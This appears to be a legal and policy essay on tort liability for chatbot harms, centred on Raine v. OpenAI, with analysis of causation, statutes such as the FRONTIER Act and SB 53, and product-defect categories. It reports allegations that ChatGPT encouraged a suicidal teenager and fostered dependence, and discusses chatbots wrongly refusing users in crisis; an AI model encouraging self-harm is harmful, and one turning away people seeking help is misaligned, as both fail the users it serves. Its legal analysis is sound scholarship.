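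Plaintiffs do lose something if they must rely on negligence instead of strict liability. A developer that tested a model carefully and still missed a danger could win a negligence case but might lose under strict liability. Plaintiffs also have more to prove in a negligence case. When a California jury weighs a product's risks against its benefits under strict liability, the plaintiff must first show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the burden of proving carelessness stays with the plaintiff.

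Warning claims may also need rewriting. Kuhl dismissed the social media plaintiffs' original warning claims because they depended on product law. The plaintiffs then claimed negligent failure to warn outside product law but alleged no facts to support it. In March 2024 she rejected that version too but let them amend it.

The same problem could arise in *Raine*. The family's *First Amended Complaint* contains two strict liability claims, one for the design and one for missing warnings, and two negligence claims covering the same faults. Kuhl dismissed all four equivalent claims because the plaintiffs had framed them as product claims. Only their separate, general negligence claim survived. If Schulman took the same approach, the Raines might have to recast all four claims. That would probably delay their case rather than defeat it, since California judges usually let plaintiffs correct how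 they have framed their claims.

Winning this argument might not help OpenAI, because a trial on negligence alone would put even more weight on its internal messages and test results.

### Few precedents, and settlements that add none

*Garcia* is the plaintiffs' best chatbot ruling, but sceptics can fairly call it narrow. It was one trial judge's preliminary decision about a companion app, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

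Later plaintiffs gain little from a settlement, because the rules of evidence generally bar them from using the payment to prove that the defendant was at fault. Outsiders also learn little from it, because a company may settle to avoid legal costs, embarrassing documents or a sympathetic plaintiff in front of a jury, as well as because it expects to lose. In *K.G.M.*, TikTok and Snap settled on undisclosed terms while Meta and YouTube went to trial, but this does not show that TikTok was more dangerous than Instagram.

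Settlements can also affect which cases set precedent. A developer facing dozens of similar suits can pay to settle those with the most damaging facts and fight the ones it expects to win. Appeals would then tend to involve weaker claims, and the binding rules might favour developers more than a typical case would justify. Plaintiffs can refuse to settle, but a bereaved parent has less reason than a company to care about the effect on later cases.

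*K.G.M.* does not fill the gap. It was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, and its verdict does not bind the juries in those cases. Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by 5 December.

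The *K.G.M.* verdict could be overturned for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. In 2023, two decisions let the social media cases proceed despite Section 230. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024) that he "vigorously" disagreed with both and wondered whether they would survive appeal. If the Court of Appeal reversed *K.G.M.* because of Section 230, it might not discuss the duty of care that matters to the ChatGPT families.

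California appeal judges have already limited who can sue. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, they refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. Unlike K.G.M., the districts did not use the platforms themselves. The decision suggests that frontier developers may owe a duty to chatbot users but not to every institution that bears the cost of the harm.

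### General and specific causation

Even if a binding ruling held that ChatGPT is a product, each family would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. As in suits over drugs and chemicals, lawyers split this problem into two questions. General causation is whether something can cause a given kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's injury. For example, a drug may double the rate of heart attacks among people who take it, yet a particular patient might have had one without it.

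For chatbots, the general question is whether long, agreeable conversations can cause suicidal thinking or delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Individual tragedies cannot settle this. People who are lonely or becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use and illness would go together even if the chatbot did no harm. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it wrote.

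Experiments are also limited, because researchers cannot ethically assign people to spend months with a model that endorses their delusions, and suicide is rare enough that a small trial could miss a real effect. Comparing users' crises before and after a developer changed a model's tone would be more informative, but the developer has most of the necessary data.

A court might not insist on such studies. If one person allegedly talked another into self-harm, a jury would read the messages without anyone asking for a population study. Chatbot plaintiffs can offer a similar record, often with every message in order. OpenAI would probably answer that this comparison assumes what the families have to prove, which is that a chatbot's words can influence a person as another human's can.

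The social media litigation shows how a judge may handle expert evidence on the general question. In September 2025 Kuhl allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts to testify that social media was generally the cause of a mental health crisis among young Americans, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Her ruling let jurors hear these opinions but did not decide whether they were correct. The experts could also draw on many years of research, while the ChatGPT families have a shorter record because ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022 and GPT-4o since May 2024.

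### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI's answer in *Raine* mostly disputes specific causation. The company told the court that a full reading of Adam Raine's chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI cited his earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's more than 100 referrals to help, and said that in his last days and weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI seems to have included the last point to answer the allegation that the chatbot cut him off from his family.

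The Raines count the same conversations differently. According to figures reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. Neither side's numbers prove much alone, so a jury would have to read the conversations in sequence. Some of the 1,275 mentions may have been attempts to get him help, and 100 referrals to a crisis line would not make up for a reply that encouraged him, if there was one.

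OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", in a passage quoted by Futurism. In its terms of use, the company prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

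OpenAI's reliance on its terms is the weakest part of its answer. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that bans questions about self-harm has plainly foreseen that people will ask them. Adam was 16, and California generally lets minors disown their contracts. The warning about factual accuracy has little to do with a claim that the chatbot fostered emotional dependence. The terms might still help OpenAI show that it took some care, and a California jury can reduce damages if it finds the injured person partly at fault.

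Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for the family, but they do not automatically defeat the claim. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause. A company also generally cannot escape liability just because a healthier user would have been harmed less. In *K.G.M.*, Meta argued that nobody can trace a teenager's mental health problems to a single app. The plaintiff had sued over four platforms, and the jury still held two companies responsible.

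A finding about Adam Raine would not carry over to the next plaintiff. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that his son's chats mentioned "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate will need to prove different facts, about how he came to fear his mother. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the order coordinating the cases rested partly on a finding that they share questions of law and fact. But those questions concern OpenAI and its model more than the life of each user.

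The families should expect close scrutiny of their private lives. Before the next round of social media trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence gives a jury another explanation for a teenager's distress. It also gives families a reason to settle, because a trial could make painful parts of their history public.

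## The view that statutes and regulators should set the standard

Some lawmakers and AI executives want public bodies to decide, before a frontier model injures anyone, how safe it must be. They object to leaving that standard to whichever jury hears the first case, but they do not necessarily think OpenAI should win its cases.

### Problems with setting standards by verdict

Because a jury decides about one person, jurors in *Raine* would hear much more about Adam Raine than about the other people a stricter design would affect. Designing ChatGPT to end every conversation that touches on suicide might have protected Adam, but it would also cut off users who are working up the courage to call a doctor. A judge can tell jurors to weigh a design's benefits, but the people who benefit are not parties to the case. A verdict also gives developers little guidance, because a jury can find a company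 negligent without explaining what it should have done instead.

Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December 2026 no court had decided whether its design was defective. Legislatures are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

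A regulator can revise its rules without waiting for another death. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on frontier models, would require a Commerce Department official to review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year.

Different states may also impose conflicting duties on developers. A jury in one state might blame OpenAI for failing to report a violent conversation to the police, while a court elsewhere might hold that a similar report violated the user's privacy. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the reasons Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan gave for an earlier draft.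 But the sponsors are mainly worried about state AI statutes. Their bill leaves general tort law in place, so juries in different states could still disagree.

### Shavell's four conditions

The standard economic treatment of this choice is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Liability reduces accidents indirectly, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Regulation constrains the firm directly, usually before any harm occurs. Shavell identifies four conditions that determine which works better.

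The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risks. If a firm understands its risks and the cost of reducing them better than a regulator does, it makes sense to hold the firm liable for the harm and let it choose the precautions. A poorly informed regulator will demand too much of some firms and too little of others. If the regulator knows more, perhaps because it has paid for research that no single firm would fund, direct rules work better.

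The second is whether the firm can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $500 million would prevent it. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But a firm with assets of $20 billion can lose no more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Strict liability would make it easier to prove that the firm owes damages, but it would not solve this problem because the firm would have no more money to pay them.

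The third is the chance that the firm will escape suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, evidence may disappear, or each person's loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If the firm in the example had an even chance of facing a successful suit, its expected loss would fall to $100 million.

The last condition is administrative cost. Courts and lawyers cost money mainly when someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to pay inspectors even in years without accidents. That usually favours liability, although a simple rule may cost less to enforce than hundreds of trials.

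Shavell concludes that existing law broadly follows this pattern. Liability mainly controls activities that lead to ordinary torts, while regulation directly constrains many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

### A suicide and a large-scale accident

When a suicide is linked to a chatbot, the knowledge condition mostly favours liability, because OpenAI has the conversations and can test how a change in training alters the model's replies. No agency has comparable information. Public health agencies may know more about suicide prevention, but they would need the company's data to judge a particular model.

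Payment is not a serious obstacle either. Fifty verdicts as large as the one in *K.G.M.*, the social media trial, would total $300 million including punitive damages, and the largest developers could pay that.

It is harder to judge how likely a developer is to escape suit. A chatbot leaves an unusually complete record of its conversations, but a family that never opens the dead person's account may not see it. Many users who become dependent or deluded will never sue. The administrative cost of regulation depends on the fault being regulated. An agency can cheaply check whether an app confirms users' ages, but supervising the tone of millions of conversations would be expensive and intrusive.

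The answers change for a large accident, such as one in which a model helps someone release a pathogen. The developer still knows the model best, but the government may know more about which groups are seeking biological weapons and what they lack. It could also collect reports from every developer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

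The payment condition strongly favors regulation. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer might remain solvent after an accident near that threshold, but a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns. It might also be impossible to prove which model an attacker had used to cause it, especially if they had consulted several.

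Regulation also looks cheaper here because few companies need close supervision. The bill's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Auditing a handful of companies would cost little compared with a large accident.

Shavell's conditions therefore support relying mainly on lawsuits for individual deaths and mainly on regulation for the largest accidents.

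### How a statute can affect a lawsuit

A legislature that regulates frontier models also has to decide what happens to tort claims. It could make compliance a full defence, often called a safe harbour, so a developer that followed the rules would owe nothing. For decades, Michigan had a similar rule that barred most suits over drugs the federal regulator had approved, but its legislature repealed it in 2023.

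Under the usual American rule, compliance with a statute or regulation is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more, because most safety rules set a minimum. Violations tend to count for more than compliance because they can support a claim of negligence per se.

Congress could also preempt state law. A preemption clause aimed at state regulators can block lawsuits too, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that the duties a jury enforces in a tort case counted as requirements, so the patient's main claims failed.

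Drafters can try to prevent this with a savings clause, which lists the laws a statute leaves alone. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a clause that expressly protects "a body of common law", meaning law made by judges. A less clear clause appeared in the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. It was supposed to preserve civil liability, but an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that it preserved nothing and that the moratorium would shield AI companies from all accountability under state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

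### What frontier AI laws and bills provide

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote that developers would have to keep the commitments in those plans or "face monetary penalties". Those penalties go to the state, not to victims. Neither law gives developers a safe harbour from tort suits, so compliance would only be evidence of care. It would be weak evidence in a case like *Raine*, because a plan for preventing mass casualties has little to do with how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager.

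The EU AI Act also does not displace civil claims. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the Act as a dedicated regime for a technology that product liability and other laws had covered only incidentally. The Act creates no right to compensation, and its recitals preserve claims under product liability law. Compliance with legal requirements gives a manufacturer little protection under the new Product Liability Directive, which allows that defense only if the requirements themselves caused the defect. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

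The FRONTIER Act contains no compliance defence for developers, but its preemption clause might still block some claims against them. The clause would bar states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations on developers concerning public disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Because of the word "requirement", a developer could cite *Riegel* against a claim that it should have warned the public about such a risk. Victims would have a good reply, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. The bill also preserves state laws that protect minors from harms such as content promoting self-harm, so it would be unlikely to affect *Raine*.

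The FRONTIER Act would give the outside evaluators who assess the largest developers much stronger protection than the developers themselves. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, which gives evaluators a true safe harbour that developers lack.

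Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft of this legislation the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it preempted state AI laws so broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many of the draft's duties closely tracked existing state laws, so states would have given up powers partly in exchange for rules they already had. The House referred the July version to committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

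Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the harm would exceed thresholds like those in California law. The draft would also preempt some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which include SB 53 and the RAISE Act according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

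Anthropic maintains that lawsuits would survive its draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk threshold does not absolve companies. Cimino defended preemption in general by pointing to the federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The device law barred the claims in *Riegel*, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court let a jury's award for plutonium contamination stand even though only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its preemption language, and following the nuclear example would better support Cimino's account.

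Hashim writes that the draft would still stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A state court could therefore award damages after a disaster but not order the developer to withdraw the model beforehand. Such an order could be worth more than a right to damages, since a developer may be unable to pay for the worst accidents.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five would regulate developers directly. None sets a rule about compensation or creates a safe harbour, so under a law limited to these principles, compliance would remain only evidence of care.

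In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on Illinois legislation about developers' liability for catastrophes, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Unlike all these safety bills, the AI LEAD Act expands the right to sue.

### The case for using both

People who favour lawsuits reply that the United States usually relies on both regulation and tort law. Carmakers must meet federal safety standards, and injured drivers can still sue them. The same is often true of medicines, the model that Sharkey favours for AI. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which proposes a federal AI transparency law and urges politicians to show restraint, also starts from the position that existing common law applies to AI.

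The economic case for combining regulation and liability follows from Shavell's conditions. Regulators lack information, so their rules will miss some dangers. Firms may escape suit or be unable to pay, so the threat of damages will be too weak to prevent other dangers. A minimum standard can address this weak deterrence, while liability gives firms a reason to act on dangers the regulator does not know about.

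The Supreme Court relied on a similar argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer argued that federal approval of its label should defeat her claim. The Court disagreed, partly because manufacturers know more about their drugs than the regulator does, especially as new risks emerge once the drugs are on the market.

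The same is true of frontier developers, perhaps more so. A developer can see how a model behaves in millions of conversations and may discover a danger the day after passing an audit. If compliance were a full defence, tort law would give the developer no reason to fix that danger until the rules required it. Embedded evaluators would reduce the developer's information advantage, because they would see much of what employees see. But they would still have to find the problem, and an agency would have to act on it.

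Regulation and jury verdicts can conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety statute expressly provided that compliance did not remove common law liability, but the Supreme Court still rejected her claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. A frontier developer could make the same argument if an agency approved a range of safeguards and a jury then faulted the company for choosing one of them. If the agency set only a minimum, juries would have more room to demand extra precautions.

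## Whether a harmful reply is a design, manufacturing or warning defect

Until a legislature sets a standard for chatbots, a family that sues under strict product liability must show a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Courts developed these categories for physical goods, where a fault affects either the whole product line or a single unit, but a harmful reply from a language model can look like both kinds of fault.

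A model writes a reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers choose this method because text tends to become dull and repetitive if the software always takes the most likely piece. If a thousand people sent the same message to the same version of a chatbot, 999 could therefore get a safe reply and one a harmful reply. The model would be identical in every case, because all copies share the same parameters (also called weights).

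Turning off the randomness in a chatbot's replies would not prevent all harmful ones. The chatbot would then give the same reply whenever a conversation was the same, but few people in a crisis type the same messages. Some conversations would still lead to harmful replies, and the developer would not know in advance which ones. Even if each reply had only an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, someone who received 1,000 replies would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

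### Departure from the intended design

California's standard definition of a manufacturing defect comes from Justice Tobriner's 1978 opinion in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* He wrote that a product with such a defect "differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other ostensibly identical units". His examples include the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation.

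The comparison with identical units does not help a family if the unit is the model, since every copy is the same. The family could argue instead that the unit is the reply, and that the harmful reply differs from the 999 safe ones as a bottle that explodes differs from sound bottles.

Comparing the reply with the result the developer intended is more promising. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec. According to the original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), those rules told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described an answer that goes against the company's safeguards as "exactly the kind of breakdown we are working to prevent". A plaintiff could quote that as an admission that the reply was not what OpenAI intended.

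A developer can respond that the harmful reply came from the design itself, because it chose to draw words at random, knew that some draws would go badly, and used the same process for the safe replies. Knowing that some units will fail is not a defence in itself, because a bottler also knows that a few bottles will explode. But a bad bottle has a physical flaw that an inspector could have found before anyone picked it up, while a harmful reply does not exist until a user prompts it. This difference is limited, because a developer can have a second model check each reply before the user sees it, much as an inspector checks bottles.

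The developer can also argue that its published rules are not a design, because a rule against encouraging self-harm specifies only the outcome the developer wants. It does not specify how the product is built, the way drawings for a bottle specify the thickness of the glass.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects to the manufacturing category for a similar reason. The Restatement (Third) treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. An airbag is meant to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so one that does this has not malfunctioned even if a passenger is hurt. An AI safety measure is usually meant to achieve a goal, such as filtering harmful content, so every harmful reply that gets through is a malfunction, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", according to The ALI Adviser's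 *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026).

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more supportive of that result. It argues that strict liability for designs and warnings has drifted back towards negligence, and that liability without fault, as for manufacturing defects, remains workable for AI systems whose errors nobody can trace to a human mistake.

A manufacturing claim appeals to plaintiffs mainly because it needs less proof. The chat log and the published rules might be enough to show that a reply departed from those rules, and no expert would have to describe a safer model. Some courts also accept circumstantial evidence that a product malfunctioned, without proof of the specific fault. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) suggested that this "malfunction doctrine" could cover AI errors that are hard to classify, but found that defective software had never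 led to a product liability verdict.

The Raines did not plead a manufacturing defect. In their complaint, they call Adam's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blame deliberate design choices. They allege that the Model Spec also instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent, which conflicted with the rule on self-harm. If so, the replies followed one part of OpenAI's plan while breaking another, and it would be awkward to call them a departure from the plan. A manufacturing claim would fit better if a server had run a damaged copy of the model or a safety filter had stopped working for an hour.

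### California's two tests for a design defect

*Barker* was a design defect case. Falling lumber injured Ray Barker as he scrambled away from a high-lift loader on sloping ground. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts, among other things.

Tobriner set out the two tests that California still uses. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. They judge with hindsight, and the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

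In *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, Justice Baxter (1994) limited the consumer-expectations test. The front wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose in a collision and, she claimed, smashed the floor into her ankles. Baxter held that ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have weighed only the design's risks and benefits. He reserved the consumer-expectations test for cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a product fell below minimum safety standards. In those cases, the manufacturer cannot use experts to argue that the design's benefits justified its risks.

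Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to prefer the consumer test. The Raines plead both tests, alleging that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then encourage self-harm. OpenAI could reply that a language model is far more complicated than the Camaro in Soule, but Baxter refused to exclude complex products from the test. He asked whether the circumstances of the failure let jurors conclude that the product fell short of commonly accepted expectations. A reply that urges a suicidal teenager on would probably meet that standard. An allegation that memory and a flattering tone created dependence over several months is closer to the wheel failure in Soule, because few jurors know what months of such conversations usually do to people.

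Relying on the consumer expectations test alone would be risky for a plaintiff. In 2026 a California appeals court upheld a ruling for Tesla against a woman whose two-year-old had started her car while the key fob was inside. She had chosen before trial to argue only that test, and the judges held that it did not apply.

Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. In states that follow this rule, the plaintiff bears much of the burden that the manufacturer bears in California. In practice the tests overlap, and most courts now weigh risks and benefits to decide what consumers can reasonably expect, according to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*.

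The alternative design can be an added safeguard rather than a differently trained model. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of content filters trained against attempts to get around them, and it treats the availability of a feasible, less risky system as evidence of a defect. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had a safeguard it could have used, because ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, and could have ended conversations about self-harm in the same way.

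Recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than telling suicidal intent from a question about a novel. The Raines allege in their own complaint that OpenAI's moderation system gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm risk score of 0%, so a safeguard that relied on that score would have missed the photograph. The family can answer that the system had flagged hundreds of earlier messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, so OpenAI could have acted sooner.

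A filter that examines one message at a time would also miss some users. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticises the companion chatbot laws in California and New York for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and not distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. A plaintiff whose relative never mentioned suicide would need to propose a safeguard that tracks whole conversations, which is probably harder to build and test.

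### An invented example of the risk-benefit test

The following figures are invented. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a year with people in crisis, and a proposed safeguard would halve the number of harmful replies. Suppose also that each harmful reply occurs in a separate conversation, 1% of harmful replies lead to an injury, and a court values each injury at $5 million.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
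|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 1,000 conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful replies a year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Injuries a year | 20 | 10 |
| Value of the injuries | $100 million | $50 million |

The safeguard prevents 10 injuries, valued at $50 million in total. If it costs $20 million a year to run, the net benefit is $30 million before counting the harm to users it wrongly refuses. If it wrongly refused 5% of users, or 50,000 people, it would still be worthwhile as long as they lost less than $600 each on average.

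Some of those losses could be serious. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that when chatbots avoid liability by refusing to engage with users in crisis, they miss a chance to help people in urgent need. Several of its authors work for Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the question, but a jury would still have to consider the argument. In the example, six extra injuries among people the chatbot wrongly turned away would cancel the net benefit.

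The result also depends on the share of harmful replies that lead to injury, which nobody knows for real chatbots. If the share were 0.4% instead of 1%, the safeguard would prevent four injuries, worth $20 million, which is exactly what it costs to run. At 0.1%, it would prevent one injury, worth $5 million, at the same cost. If the evidence could not settle the share, the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The developer would lose on this point in California, where it bears that burden, but would win in a state that requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design.

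A plaintiff who won this argument could still lose on causation. Baxter held in *Soule* that a defect is not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened without it. The safeguard in the example stops half of the harmful replies, so each of the 20 injured people has only an even chance that it would have protected them. That falls just short of "more likely than not", so all 20 would lose on these statistics alone. If it cut the rate to 0.9 per 1,000 instead of 1, the chance would rise to 55% and all 20 could win, although the safeguard would have saved only 11 of them.

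Evidence from the conversation could change those odds. An expert could rerun it many times with the safeguard switched on and count how often the harmful reply appeared. Reruns that started earlier in the conversation would be less reliable, because the person would have written different messages after getting different replies. A long history of dangerous exchanges might help the plaintiff more, because the safeguard would have had many chances to intervene.

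Even with the safeguard, 10 people a year would be injured. If no better design was feasible, they would probably lose a design claim based on risks and benefits. If courts treated every harmful reply as a manufacturing defect, all 10 could recover, for a total of $50 million a year. The developer would still want the safeguard, because spending $20 million on it would reduce damages by $50 million. Geistfeld's perfection tax would discourage safety mainly if a reply counted as defective only when the developer had tried to prevent it. A developer with no rules or filters for self-harm could then avoid manufacturing claims, though not design claims.

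### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

Developers rarely publish the numbers this example needs, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. In an automated evaluation, 91% of its replies complied with the company's desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version.

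Multiplying these figures gives meaningless totals. Applying the 9% failure rate to 150,000 people gives 13,500 bad replies a week, and applying the invented 1% injury rate to those replies gives 135 injuries.

OpenAI's error rates on its test conversations cannot be used to predict how often its models fail in ordinary use, mainly because the company chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

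The 0.15% is also a share of users, not of replies, and one user may receive hundreds of replies in a week. The figure is uncertain because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to detect such rare conversations. A reply can break the company's guidelines without being harmful, for example if it is kind and sensible but leaves out a crisis line. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The data do not show how many bad replies led to an injury.

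The 77% figure is for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Adam used GPT-4o, so the figure doesn't describe the model in *Raine*. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published only a comparison from this work, in which experts found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in challenging self-harm and suicide conversations.

Relative figures are more useful in a design case. The failure rate in the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, and OpenAI separately estimated a 65% reduction in non-compliant replies in real use. A plaintiff could cite these figures as evidence that a safer version was feasible. A 65% reduction would also exceed the causation threshold in the invented example, if it applied equally to the replies that cause injuries. OpenAI could respond that it made these improvements about six months after Adam died and that they do not show what was possible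 when it released GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the rate of bad replies in real use before the change, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the change prevented, but plaintiffs can ask for that rate in discovery.

### What a warning has to cover

Chatbots commonly carry a short notice that they can make mistakes, which covers errors such as a wrong date or a made-up quotation. A parent reading it would not learn that a child may become dependent on the chatbot, or that the chatbot may respond to suicidal thoughts with approval. The Raines allege that OpenAI should have warned about psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and the special dangers to minors.

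Warning claims depend on what the maker knew or should have known, so a general notice that replies may contain errors could even count against the developer. It shows the company knew replies could go wrong but mentioned only the mildest consequence.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, says these claims often depend on how visible a warning is, when users see it and how often it is repeated, not just on whether it appears in the terms of service. It suggests that developers consider showing warnings at moments of heightened risk and repeating them in long sessions. A chatbot can do this more easily than a power tool can, because it can respond to what the user has just typed.

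The plaintiff also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. Someone in a suicidal crisis may well ignore one. The Raines' stronger argument is that they, as Adam's parents, could have prevented or monitored his use if they had known the risk. The family of an adult who lived alone would have a weaker claim. A warning to users would not have helped Suzanne Adams either, because her son was the one talking to ChatGPT.

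Warnings are central to Geistfeld's alternative to the perfection tax. He wants courts to return to an older version of the consumer-expectations test, under which a safety measure is defective only if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be risk-free, so one harmful reply would not automatically be a malfunction. This reasoning works well for an adult who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but it is less persuasive for a frightened 15-year-old, who may understand the warning and still trust the chatbot. A warning also should not excuse a danger that the developer could reasonably have removed, because courts generally expect manufacturers to fix such dangers instead of just disclosing them.

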